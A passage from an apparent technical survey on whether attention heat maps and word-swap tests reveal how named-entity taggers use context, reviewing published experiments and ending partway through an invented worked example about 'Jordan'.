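To test the second property, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For one negative film review, the heat map highlighted "waste", but the median change was only 0.006. The output also barely changed for many other texts, including some in which one word had a very large weight. The clearest exception was hospital records that the model had classified as showing diabetes, where shuffling changed the predictions a lot, probably because a few words in each record are decisive.

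Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that some of these tasks don't need attention. They trained the same network with every attention weight fixed to the same value. F1 fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset, from 0.942 to 0.934 on another and from 0.831 to 0.822 on short film reviews. It fell more on the diabetes records, from 0.775 to 0.706. They commented that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news datasets from their later experiments.

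The uniform baseline is worth running for any tagger, but it doesn't make the heat maps from those datasets trustworthy. If a network does as well with uniform weights, its improvement over simpler models is no reason to trust its map. The baseline also doesn't prove that a trained network ignores its weights, because one network can depend on weights that another can do without. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) reports that an LSTM trained with uniform weights lost only 0.8 points of accuracy on IMDb film reviews, while an LSTM trained with ordinary attention lost 6.3 points when the researchers made its weights uniform at test time.

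### Adversarial weights

Shuffling is random, so Jain and Wallace also searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. In simplified form, they looked for weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ that solve

$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}} \ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}), \hat{y}(\alpha)) \le \varepsilon$$

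Here $\alpha$ is the original set of weights and $\hat{y}$ is the output. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that put their weight on entirely different words. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the label probabilities. The limit $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 for classification, so a label's probability could fall from 0.90 to 0.89 but no lower.

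The search often found weights that were almost as far from the original ones as possible. For the review with "waste", it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map that highlights either word is misleading.

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the search adjusts the weights freely, although a trained attention layer has to compute them from the text. The search also handles each text separately. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so the search can adjust 179 weights while keeping a single output steady. They were not surprised that it succeeds.

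They also trained the network eight times from different random starting points to see how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs. The weights were much the same across runs on the short film reviews. They differed considerably for the records classified as not showing diabetes, so a large JSD from the adversarial search is less impressive there.

Their stricter test was to train a whole network to imitate the original's predictions while attending elsewhere. For each text, it minimises

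$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

The subscripts $a$ and $b$ stand for the adversary and the original network, KL is another measure of how far apart two sets of weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how much training rewards the adversary for attending differently. For each of the four remaining datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found an adversary with about the same F1 as the original, an average JSD of 0.41 to 0.51 and an average TVD of at most 0.036. These adversaries had to change the predictions more than Jain and Wallace's search did to move the weights as far, but they still support the core finding that very different attention can accompany nearly the same predictions.

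Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the adversary's weights are as good as the original ones by giving each set to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. The network used those weights to average its word vectors in both training and testing. The table gives its F1 with each set.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
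| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network does better with the original weights than with weights it learns itself, and the adversary's weights are much worse on three of the four datasets. Attention in the original LSTM therefore picks out words that are informative about the label. But the experiment measures how useful those words are to a second network. The LSTM could give "waste" a large weight, and "waste" could be a good clue, even if the LSTM's prediction came from information about the rest of the review stored in the state at "waste".

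The remaining disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention provides one possible explanation, so finding another set of weights does not make the first explanation false. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that several explanations may be plausible, but would want a model to highlight all of them. If either "flight" or "leaves in two hours" is enough for a tagger to label "Jordan" as LOC, moving the weight from one to the other could leave the label unchanged. That would refute the claim that the tagger needs "flight", but not the claim that it uses it.

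### Deleting the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim than Jain and Wallace did. They asked only whether attention identifies the important states among those the attention layer receives, not whether it identifies the important words. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one, as in the bottom row of the "Jordan" example. Without the rescaling, the layer's output would shrink towards zero, and the classifier would never have seen such outputs in training.

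"Is Attention Interpretable?" (Serrano and Smith, 2019) first compares the effect of deleting the largest attention weight with that of deleting a random one. Its main networks attend first to words and then to sentences, and the experiment altered only the weights on sentences. Deleting the largest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than deleting a random one, and the exceptions came mostly when the two weights were close. But the effects were often tiny, even when the weights differed by 0.4. In 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither deletion changed the label. Most of these documents had few sentences, so a single sentence was often a large part of the text.

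Repetition may account for some of this, since a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences. Serrano and Smith therefore also deleted weights one at a time, largest first, until the label changed. If attention ranks importance well, the label should change after few deletions. They compared this order with a random order and with one based on the gradient for each weight.

Deleting the largest attention weights first usually changed the label in fewer deletions than deleting weights in random order, but ordering them by gradient often took fewer still. In every network with an LSTM-like or convolutional layer below the attention, the gradient order needed fewer deletions than the attention order in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the reverse. Networks that attend to all the words directly often kept their label until a large share of the weights had been deleted,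 even though most weights in a text of hundreds of words are tiny, so deleting only the weights of the few brightest words in their heat maps often didn't change the label.

Serrano and Smith repeated the test with less mixing below the attention layer. When a convolution let each state draw on only two words on either side, the label changed after far fewer deletions. With no mixing, it changed after fewer still, and attention generally did about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's result for words processed separately. It counts against using a map from the upper layers of a transformer, where each position also mixes information from other words. Serrano and Smith caution that they tested only text classifiers, and that self-attention, where each token has its own row of weights, may behave differently.

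### From whole texts to single words

Vashishth and colleagues give the first of two arguments that attention should matter more in a tagger than in these text classifiers. They think the negative results are specific to tasks with a single input text. In those classifiers, a word's score depends only on the word's own state and some learned parameters. They argue that such attention is a gate that lets more or less of each state through. They expect the weights to matter when the score also depends on a second text or on the word being produced.

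Vashishth and colleagues found that training and testing with uniform weights lowered accuracy on single texts by about 0.5 points on average. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9%, which is about what guessing among its three labels would give. In the network as they describe it, the classifier receives only a weighted average of the first sentence's states, and the second sentence affects the result only by setting the weights. With uniform weights, the classifier therefore gets no information about the second sentence. The drop in accuracy follows from this design and doesn't establish that heat maps are more faithful for sentence-pair tasks than for single texts.

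Translation is closer to tagging because each output word has its own row of weights. One translation system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 31.3 to 20.9 when the weights were uniform in both training and testing, and to 1.9 when they were uniform only in testing. Again, the system had no other way to choose which source word to translate next, while a tagger already has the word it must label at the right position.

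Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled the attention weights in BERT, which did substantial damage even for single texts. This is their most relevant result for a transformer tagger. They say this is because each row depends on the token doing the attending, so their gate argument doesn't apply. However, shuffling several layers also destroys fixed patterns, such as attention to the previous token, and gives later layers inputs unlike any in training. The result shows that BERT depends on roughly correct weights, but not that any particular bright cell determines a label.

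The second argument, from Tutek and Šnajder (2020) in *Staying True to Your Word*, blames the training objective. A text classifier has to get only one label right per text, so training doesn't require the state at each word to keep information about that word. The LSTM can spread the evidence for the label over all the states, which makes them nearly interchangeable. When Tutek and Šnajder gave the classifier one state at a time from an ordinary network trained on news articles, it gave the predicted label an average probability of 0.89.

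They tried several remedies, including a penalty for states that are far from their word vectors ("tying") and an extra task of predicting hidden words. The table shows how much F1 fell when they shuffled the trained attention weights.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Tying | Predicting hidden words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 5.0 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| News articles (AG News) | 3.9 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
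| Newsgroup posts | 14.1 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
| IMDb reviews | 13.4 | 43.3 | 26.5 |

Before shuffling, F1 was at most 1.4 points lower than with ordinary training. These numbers are for a network that scores words with a small neural layer. Predicting hidden words did not always help when the network used dot-product scores. Tutek and Šnajder also say that the remedies don't make attention a foolproof explanation, since greater sensitivity to the weights does not prove that a large weight marks an important word.

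A tagger has a word-level objective because it has to label every word. This is a reason to expect its states to differ more from word to word than a text classifier's, and its attention weights to matter more, but Tutek and Šnajder tested only text classifiers. The objective may also help least with the words that matter most here, such as "flight", "leaves" and "hours". These words all take the label O, so training a name tagger on the labels alone does little to keep their states distinct. BERT's original training on hidden words helps somewhat, though fine-tuning could weaken this effect.

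### Replacing every map with its average

Hassid and colleagues tested tagging directly. Besides the maps in which each token attends only to itself, they tried replacing each head's maps with that head's average map over many sentences:

$$C^h = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} A_i^h$$

Here $A_i^h$ is the map that head $h$ computes for sentence $i$, and $D$ is a set of unlabelled sentences. We average the maps cell by cell, so the result depends on positions and not on words. Suppose a head's average row for the third token is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). "Jordan" then has that row in both "flight to Jordan" and "thank you Jordan". The value vectors still come from the actual words, so different information reaches "Jordan" in the two phrases, but the head can no longer give "flight" more weight than "thank".

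The table gives F1 for name tagging and part-of-speech tagging on CoNLL-2003 with the smaller RoBERTa. The distance-only map puts the most weight on the token itself and less on tokens further away.

| Attention maps | Names | Parts of speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Average of each head | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Distance only | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Identity (each token attends only to itself) | 0.55 | 0.87 |

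The difference between the identity and average maps measures the benefit of letting information pass between positions. It is 0.34 for names and 0.06 for parts of speech. The benefit of choosing the weights for each sentence, measured by the difference between the average and original maps, is only 0.03 for names and zero for parts of speech. So this tagger benefits greatly from information at other positions, but it gets nearly all of that benefit with maps that don't depend on the words in the sentence.

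The larger RoBERTa gave almost the same results, with 0.93, 0.89 and 0.56 for names. Average maps from a different dataset worked just as well for the smaller model. Hassid and colleagues found that about 90% of the average maps have a diagonal pattern, in which each token attends mostly to itself or its neighbours, and about 40% put most of their weight on special tokens.

This is a problem for using one sentence's heat map as proof of context use. A bright cell between "Jordan" and the word before it may also appear in that head's average map. If so, that attention could still carry useful context, but it wouldn't be evidence that the tagger had recognised a cue. A simple precaution is to print the head's average map beside the map for the sentence.

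The small loss of 0.03 is an average over all names, many of which a tagger can label without context. Sentence-specific weights might matter much more for ambiguous names like "Jordan". The gap of 0.34 is an imperfect measure of context use, because the identity map also stops words within a name from attending to each other and puts the network in conditions far from those it was trained in.

The new classifier on top of the frozen encoder could also learn to compensate for the changed maps, as the LSTMs trained with uniform weights did, so a finished tagger would probably lose more accuracy if someone replaced its maps at test time. Fine-tuning could make a tagger rely more on sentence-specific weights, as Hassid and colleagues acknowledge. To test a particular tagger, one would replace its maps with its own average maps, without retraining, and count how many labels change, counting ambiguous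 names separately.

The encoders in this experiment were BERT, RoBERTa and the original DeBERTa. The numbers may not hold for DeBERTaV3 and ModernBERT, two newer encoders that *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) singles out as major improvements. Across their six tasks, Hassid and colleagues found that better models lost more performance when average maps replaced the original ones, so newer encoders might lose even more. ModernBERT also alternates between local and global attention, according to *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026). In its local layers, a token can attend only to nearby tokens, so part of the map is fixed before training begins.

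### The same gain without attention

Li, Fu and Ma (2020) show in *Why Attention?* that a different change to the network, without attention weights, can improve a tagger by a similar amount to adding attention. So an improvement from adding attention does not by itself support the attention map.

They start with a weakness of the bidirectional LSTM: at each word, the tagger simply adds the scores from the left and right sides. Consider "and" in four phrases. It is inside a title in "Key and Peele" (a television show) and "You and I" (a song), but not in "Key and I" or "You and Peele". Let $p$ be what the left side adds to the score for "inside a title" over O, $q$ what the right side adds, and $c$ a constant. The tagger then needs

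$$p_{\text{Key}} + q_{\text{Peele}} + c > 0, \qquad p_{\text{You}} + q_{\text{I}} + c > 0$$

$$p_{\text{Key}} + q_{\text{I}} + c < 0, \qquad p_{\text{You}} + q_{\text{Peele}} + c < 0$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives a positive total, but adding the last two makes the same total negative. That is impossible, so the tagger gets at most three of the four right, however many layers each direction has. Li and colleagues prove that a CRF doesn't fully solve the problem.

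Self-attention on top of the LSTMs removes the limit because it lets the two sides interact. Cross-BiLSTM, a purely recurrent design, also removes it, because the second layer of each LSTM reads the first-layer states from both directions. The table shows average F1 over six runs on OntoNotes, a large mixed corpus, and WNUT 2017, a set of social media texts with unfamiliar names.

| Tagger | OntoNotes | WNUT 2017 |
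| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary bidirectional LSTM | 87.75 | 40.68 |
| Cross-BiLSTM, no attention | 88.27 | 42.85 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 88.40 | 42.26 |

Neither remedy is clearly better. The gains are modest, and on WNUT the standard deviation of the ordinary LSTM's score between runs (1.78) was almost as large. OpenTag also puts attention on top of a bidirectional LSTM, so some of its improvement might come from repairing the same weakness, regardless of what its heat map highlights.

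Li and colleagues also print heat maps, but they test their reading of them. The ordinary LSTM found only "White" in "the White house", while the version with attention found the whole name. In the maps for that phrase, two heads give most of their weight to the previous word and another to the next. To see which labels depend on the attention layer, they set parts of the classifier's input to zero at test time. The full tagger correctly marked 90.1% of the words in the middle of a name. This fell by 28 points with only the LSTM states left, and by 4 with only the attention outputs left. Removing the attention outputs also brought back the mistake in "the White house".

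The test also supports the paper's interpretation of the head that looks at the next word. A tagger needs the next word to tell the start of a longer name from a one-word name. The share of first words marked correctly fell by 12 points when only that head's output was kept, and by at least 87 points when only the output of one of the other four heads was kept.

This is much better evidence than a heat map alone, but it doesn't isolate context, because the LSTM states and the attention outputs can each carry information about both the target word and its surroundings. The heads appear to follow fixed patterns, like most of the average maps in RoBERTa. The result also depends on the label. With only the LSTM states left, the tagger marked the first words of longer names slightly more often than before, by 1.2 points. A heat map beside one of those labels would show attention that usually wasn't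 necessary for producing the label.

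## Changing the words to see whether the labels depend on context

The simplest way to test whether a label depends on context is to change the other words and run the tagger again. This doesn't require attention weights, so it works on a commercial tagger that returns only labels. It also covers every way context can affect a label, including through a CRF. One can hide the context, hide the target token, or make the two suggest different labels.

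### Hiding one half of the input

Giving the tagger "Jordan" alone instead of "The flight to Jordan leaves in two hours" hides the context. The name should keep its spelling and capital letter. The probability should be recorded as well as the label, because the context may have raised the probability of LOC from 0.60 to 0.99 without changing the label. However, a single word is a strange input for a tagger trained on sentences, and this may be why the label changes, if it does.

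One can also replace only the target word with a placeholder, as in "The flight to ___ leaves in two hours", and check how often the tagger still gives the correct label. This test has the same drawback, because a tagger that has never seen the placeholder may do badly even if it normally uses the context.

Training separate models on the word alone and on its context alone avoids the strangeness. Agarwal and colleagues did this with a recurrent tagger, a bidirectional LSTM with a CRF. It starts from pretrained GloVe vectors, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. Their word-only model is a logistic regression on that vector. Their context-only model keeps the LSTMs and the CRF, but at each word it receives only the left-to-right state from the word before and the right-to-left state from the word after, so the word itself is excluded. The table gives F1 per token. The first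 two columns are for models trained on CoNLL-2003, and the last is for models trained on MUC-6.

| Recurrent tagger | CoNLL-2003 | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 91.0 | 63.6 | 90.9 |
| Word only | 77.2 | 53.4 | 73.4 |
| Context only | 59.8 | 30.2 | 61.1 |
| Left context only | 50.8 | 28.4 | 64.7 |
| Right context only | 56.6 | 29.6 | 59.2 |

BERT's first three CoNLL-2003 scores were 92.5, 80.3 and 51.6, so with both designs the word is a much better guide to the label than the context is.

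A good context-only score may come from conventions that the training and test data share, rather than from cues like "flight to". When models are given context from only one side, the left is more useful in MUC-6, where about 35% of the person names in the test data follow a title such as "Mr." The right is more useful in CoNLL-2003, probably because digits follow team names in sports results. On Wikipedia text, which has few such patterns, the context-only score falls by half.

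### What context could supply and what a tagger uses

The context-only model's score of 59.8 measures how much information about the labels that model can get from the context. It had to learn from context because it had nothing else. The full recurrent tagger may leave much of that information unused, so the 59.8 doesn't show how much context the full tagger uses.

Suppose a test set has 100 names. The word alone is enough to label 75 of them, the context alone is enough for 50, and 40 names are in both groups. A tagger that labels every name it can will get 75 + 50 − 40 = 85 right. It could do this by using the word for 75 names and the context for the other 10, or by using the context for 50 and the word for the other 35. The three scores of 75, 50 and 85 would be the same in both cases.

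Agarwal and colleagues measured the overlap by counting a word as correct if either word-only BERT or context-only BERT labelled it correctly. This gave 92.5 F1 on CoNLL-2003, the same as full BERT. On Wikipedia it gave 86.8, while full BERT scored only 75.2. So full BERT mislabels many words in the Wikipedia data that it could have labelled correctly from the word alone or the context alone.

This method overstates how well any pair of models performs, because it assumes that someone knows in advance which of the two is right. On CoNLL-2003, the context-only recurrent tagger and context-only BERT score 59.8 and 51.6 separately, and 83.7 together. If these were plain accuracies, two models with unrelated errors would reach about 81. The two models therefore label largely different words correctly, and a context-only score depends heavily on which model produces it.

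A newer example of unused context comes from *Padārtha* (Sarkar, Ray and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of names in the Sanskrit epic *Mahābhārata*. According to the paper's statistical analysis, context carries more information about a name's type than the name itself does. Yet the fine-tuned models tend to give an ambiguous name its most common type.

### A tagger with gates

Agarwal and colleagues also tried to see what a tagger relies on when it has both halves. They built a version of the recurrent tagger that keeps the word vector $x^w$ and the context vector $x^c$ apart until the last step, where it adds them:

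$$x = g_w x^w + g_c x^c$$

The gates $g_w$ and $g_c$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from both vectors. The table gives their averages on CoNLL-2003.

| Words | Context gate | Word gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names, correct label | 0.906 | 0.831 |
| Names, wrong label | 0.906 | 0.651 |
| Other words, correct label | 0.613 | 0.897 |
| Other words, wrong label | 0.900 | 0.613 |

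For names, the context gate is the same whether the label is right or wrong, but the word gate is much lower when the label is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the tagger relies too heavily on the word.

That conclusion may be correct, but the gates are weak evidence for it. A gate scales a vector, just as an attention weight does, and its value means little without the length of that vector. Someone who looked only at the first row could argue that the tagger relies mostly on context. Even a tagger that balances its evidence well would have lower word gates when it makes errors, if it turns the gate down for unfamiliar words and those words are harder to label. Setting a gate to zero and checking whether the label changed would have been more informative.

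### What people can tell from the context

Some contexts don't determine a word's type, so no tagger could get the label from context except by luck. To find out how common this is, Agarwal and colleagues hid the target word and asked three annotators for its type. They used 200 cases that the context-only recurrent tagger had labelled wrongly and 20 that it had labelled correctly. Annotators could choose several types, and the one with the most votes counted as their answer.

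People were right in 17 of the 20 cases that the tagger had got right. In the other 200, they were right in 47 cases (23.5%), agreed on a wrong label in 55.5% and had no majority in 21%. In one of the 47, the sentence said that the government was unlikely to bring a company to its knees over its debts, and the company's name was the hidden word. In one case that people got wrong, the sentence described a brawl between students and "restaurant owners in ___". They chose a location, as both context-only models did, but the hidden word was "October".

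The "October" example shows why a tagger that always followed the context would do badly. But the 55.5% can't be applied to names in general, because a context-only model had already failed on all 200 cases.

The annotators also labelled the same 200 words without their sentences. The word-only model was right on 146 of them, and the annotators were right on 116 of those and on 16 of the other 54. In total, they labelled 132 of the 200 correctly, compared with 47 from the context. The choice of cases tilts this comparison against context. Some of the annotators' errors reflect the conventions of the corpus, in which "Philadelphia" is usually a sports team and so an organisation.

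BERT and people often failed on different cases. With the target hidden, BERT was right on 65.9% of the cases that people got right and on 49.3% of those they got wrong. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that BERT had seen similar contexts in training. If so, it was using context, but possibly by relying on patterns in Reuters news that mean nothing to a reader.

### Putting a name in the wrong kind of context

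The strongest of the three tests makes the name and the context disagree. The experimenter puts a typical person's name after "The flight to", keeps the rest of the sentence fixed, and records whether the label matches the name or the context. The input contains both a name and a context, so there is no placeholder that could affect the label.

Swapping names can mislead when the new context doesn't determine the type. *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "James won the league". If a team's name replaces "James", the sentence still makes sense, but the correct label becomes ORG. A tagger that outputs ORG will be marked wrong if the scoring still uses PER. When Ghaddar and colleagues shuffled names at random across the CoNLL-2003 test set and kept the old types, the larger BERT scored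 only 25.5 F1.

They therefore built a benchmark from natural Wikipedia sentences containing names with several meanings, such as "Obama", which is also a city in Japan. They kept a sentence if an older tagger confidently gave the name the wrong type while a simple model that saw only the nearby words gave the right one, as in "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture". This produced 5,275 conflict sentences. A control set of 5,192 sentences contains the same names in uses that the older tagger labelled correctly, such as Obama the president. The table gives F1 for taggers trained on CoNLL-2003.

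| Tagger | CoNLL-2003 test | Conflict sentences | Control sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM with Flair vectors | 93.0 | 27.6 | 99.6 |
| LSTM with ELMo vectors | 92.5 | 31.7 | 98.2 |
| LSTM with BERT vectors | 91.9 | 38.3 | 98.1 |
| Fine-tuned BERT-base | 92.2 | 75.5 | 98.7 |
| Fine-tuned BERT-large | 92.9 | 75.6 | 98.5 |

The control set rules out the explanation that the taggers can't handle Wikipedia. Comparing it with the conflict set also gives positive evidence of context use. A tagger that ignored context would have to give "Obama" the same label in both uses and would get one of them wrong. BERT gets most of both sets right, so its labels for many of these names must depend on the context. The errors on the conflict sentences are harder to generalise from, because Ghaddar and colleagues chose sentences that another tagger had mislabelled.

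Scores in the first column barely predict those in the second. The tagger with the best CoNLL-2003 score has the worst conflict score. Ghaddar and colleagues then changed how they trained BERT-large by hiding some names, adding noise to the vectors of others and freezing the lower half of the network. Its conflict score rose from 75.6 to 89.7, while its CoNLL-2003 score stayed at 92.8. Using context hardly raises a tagger's score on the standard benchmark, so a separate test is needed to find out whether a tagger uses it.

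Ghaddar and colleagues attribute BERT's advantage to its original training, in which it learned to predict hidden words. When they fine-tuned a BERT with random weights above the word vectors, its conflict score fell to about the LSTMs' level.

Ghaddar and colleagues also looked at the attention maps. In the last two layers of the ordinary BERT-large, almost all of the 16 heads put their largest weight on the name. The tagger was still using context, since it labelled about three quarters of the conflict sentences correctly. By the last layers, the vector at the name has probably already taken in the context. After the new training, fewer heads in the upper layers pointed to the name, which Ghaddar and colleagues take as a sign of more attention to context. The conflict scores support that interpretation, but the head counts alone would not have established it.

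### Replacing a name with another of the same type

A gentler swap replaces one person's name with another, so the correct label stays the same. If context decides the tagger's label, that label should stay the same too. In *Entity-Switched Datasets*, Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020) replaced every person's name in the CoNLL-2003 test data with a name typical of a particular country, using 20 names per country and averaging the scores. The table gives F1 on person names.

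| Names in the test data | Word-based recurrent tagger | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 96.7 | 98.2 |
| Common American | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| Indian | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| Nigerian | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Indonesian | 88.7 | 92.0 |
| Vietnamese | 84.2 | 89.8 |

The surrounding words are the same in every row, so the name must cause the differences in score. Scores varied far more between individual names than between countries. The recurrent tagger scored 98.4 with "Chris Collins" and 37.9 with the Vietnamese name "My On", which looks like two ordinary English words.

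A drop in accuracy shows that the label depends on the name and that the context was not enough to label an unfamiliar name correctly. A small drop is harder to interpret, because BERT may label most Vietnamese names correctly either by using the context or because its pretraining data contained many Vietnamese names.

Swapping organisations takes more care, because a sentence about withdrawing money from a bank makes no sense if the bank is replaced by a hospital. Agarwal and colleagues therefore swapped organisations only within groups such as banks, airlines and newspapers. Replacing names of all types with Vietnamese ones lowered BERT's score from 94.4 to 88.2 and the recurrent tagger's from 91.2 to 73.6. In a sentence about an interview with "the Italian newspaper", the recurrent tagger labelled the original "Gazzetta dello Sport" as an organisation but both the Indian and the Vietnamese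 replacement as a person, although the word "newspaper" should have been enough to show that each was an organisation. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the mismatch between "Italian" and the new names doesn't explain these errors, since in another sentence the tagger correctly labelled a person described as German, whichever country the name came from.

Even careful matching produces some swaps that don't fit the sentence. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026) describes a tagger that finds personal information in 35 languages, and reports a check of how well replacement names fit their sentences. Reviewers accepted 97 of 140 replacements drawn at random from the same language and type, and 107 of 140 chosen to suit the sentence. When roughly a quarter to a third of swaps fail, F1 could fall largely because the sentences no longer make sense. Someone should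 therefore read the swapped sentences, or at least a sample of them, before running the test.

Graehl also replaced organisation names during training, half the times an example came up. F1 on organisations fell to 68.2, from 75.1 for a tagger trained on the original names. In a shorter experiment that continued training an existing tagger, replacement made no clear difference to the overall score. The tagger marked 366 organisations instead of 343, but only 255 were correct, compared with 250 before. Graehl considers this consistent with some reliance on memorised names, but notes that the replacements may also have fitted their sentences badly. Neither experiment changes the names given to a finished tagger, so neither measures how much its labels depend on them. Graehl lists that test, using names from other languages and regions in otherwise unchanged sentences, as an open question.

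A tagger in the same project apparently learned to rely on misleading context, the position of a name. Graehl's training data included Korean text translated from English, in which the given name often came before the family name. Korean puts the family name first, and the tagger trained on this data labelled 65 of 79 Korean family names in the evaluation data as given names.

### Names that look like something else

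In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. They put each name into five short texts that would make sense about either a person or the similarly named thing. One example is "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site", where Adomite is a surname that resembles the mineral adamite.

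The traditional tagger Flair found 96.5% of common American first names in these texts, 83% of the ambiguous names and 41% of the names that resemble minerals. The language model GPT-5-mini found 99.6% of the common names and 86% of the ambiguous ones. Survey participants recognised 97% of common names and 66% of selected ambiguous names that models often miss.

These results show that the spelling of a name strongly affects the label. They are not evidence that the models ignore context, because Pham and colleagues chose contexts that don't settle which label is right. Most of the models they examined in detail gave at least 10% of the ambiguous names different labels in different texts. Since the name stayed the same, the rest of the text must have changed the label. Pham and colleagues count this inconsistency as a fault, which it is for privacy software, but it also shows that the models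 use context.

It helps to change one kind of word at a time. *MemoReason* (2026), a study of question answering, replaces names and numbers separately in documents without changing the correct answer. One model's accuracy fell by 3.8 points when only the names changed, and another's fell by 4.5 points when only the numbers and dates changed. A test on CoNLL-2003 should also change names and numbers separately, because the tagger may use the digits in a sports result to label a team.

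### Replacing the names of the labels

Some tests of memorisation change the labels but keep the names and context the same. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition in the Era of Large Language Models*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned eight language models to copy out a sentence with labels around the names. They then repeated the training with the labels ORG, PER, LOC and MISC replaced by A, B, C and D. On CoNLL-2003, average F1 changed by −0.17 points when the instructions explained the symbols and by +0.01 when they didn't. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the models recognise names and do not rely on memorised links between names and labels.

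The experiment can't show that the model uses context. A model that has memorised "Albright" as a person needs to learn only that people are now labelled B, and the training sentences contain thousands of examples. It would then score as well as before without looking at any other word. Replacing the labels shows only that the model doesn't need their usual names.

Zhan and colleagues also argue that the models had not memorised the test data, because the same models scored far lower without fine-tuning, when given only five examples in the prompt. This is reasonable evidence against memorised answers. But a model can have learned thousands of names without having learned the annotation rules of CoNLL-2003, and many of the names in the test set also appear in the fine-tuning data.

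One of Zhan and colleagues' own examples suggests that knowledge of names does matter. In a sentence about "Permian cash prices", the correct label for "Permian" is MISC, but a fine-tuned Llama model labelled it LOC. They attribute the error to the model's prior association of "Permian" with a region. Testing whether such a model uses context would require keeping the labels and changing the sentences.

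### Removing one feature at a time

The tests so far give one result for the whole context. Removal-based explanations try to divide the effect among separate parts of the input. LIME, a widely used method, removes random sets of features, records the probability of the prediction each time, and fits a linear model to the results:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't, and $\phi_i$ is the feature's importance.

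In *EXSEQREG*, Güngör, Güngör and Uskudarli (2020) adapt LIME to sequence labelling. Each word of a name has its own label, so explaining one label at a time can split up a single decision. The paper therefore treats all the words of a name as one region and calculates the probability of each type for the whole region from the scores of its words. It then removes one feature at a time and records how much each probability changes. A linear regression turns these changes into importance values, which are negative when a feature counts against a type. A removed feature is coded as −1 and a feature that was never there as 0, because LIME's coding does not distinguish the two.

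Their demonstration uses grammatical features of the words inside names, in Turkish and Finnish, so it explains how a tagger uses the name itself and not its context. But the boundary between name and context is less clear in these languages than in English. In "Ali Sami Yen Stadyumu'nda", the ending of the last word means "at", so a cue that would come before the name in English is part of the name in Turkish. To study the use of context in English, one would apply the same method to the words outside the name.

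Güngör and colleagues check the importance values by comparing them with how strongly each feature is associated with each type in the data. Agreement is reassuring, but a feature can be associated with a type without the tagger relying on it. A better check is to make a prediction from the values and test it on new sentences.

Removing cues one at a time has faults that regression cannot correct. The method is reliable only if the cues' separate effects add up to their joint effect. Suppose the probability of LOC for "Jordan" is 0.90, and falls to 0.85 without "flight" and to 0.86 without "leaves in two hours". The two effects add up to 0.09. If the probability without either cue is 0.30, their joint effect is 0.60, and removing the cues separately misses most of it.

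Removing words also damages the sentence. Without "to", the example becomes "The flight Jordan leaves in two hours", and a tagger might now treat "Jordan" as the name of the flight. The probability of LOC would fall partly because the meaning of the sentence has changed.

The same faults affect deletion metrics, which score an explanation by deleting the words it ranks highest and measuring how far the probability falls. These metrics are also circular, because a method that ranks words by the effect of deleting them will do well on a metric that deletes them. To reduce these problems, one can replace words instead of deleting them, remove related words together, and compare the fall with the fall from removing the same number of random words.

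### A worked test with "Jordan"

All the numbers in this example are invented. Someone writes 200 pairs of sentences like these:

- We flew to Jordan in May.
- We spoke to Jordan in May.

Other pairs use names such as "Sydney" and "Florence", which can also be a place or a person. Only the cue changes within a pair, and the right label changes from LOC to PER. A tagger would change all 200 labels if it always used the cue correctly and none if it ignored the cue.

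Suppose that the label changes in 70 pairs, or 35%. With $\hat{p} = 0.35$, $n = 200$ and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson formula for a 95% interval gives

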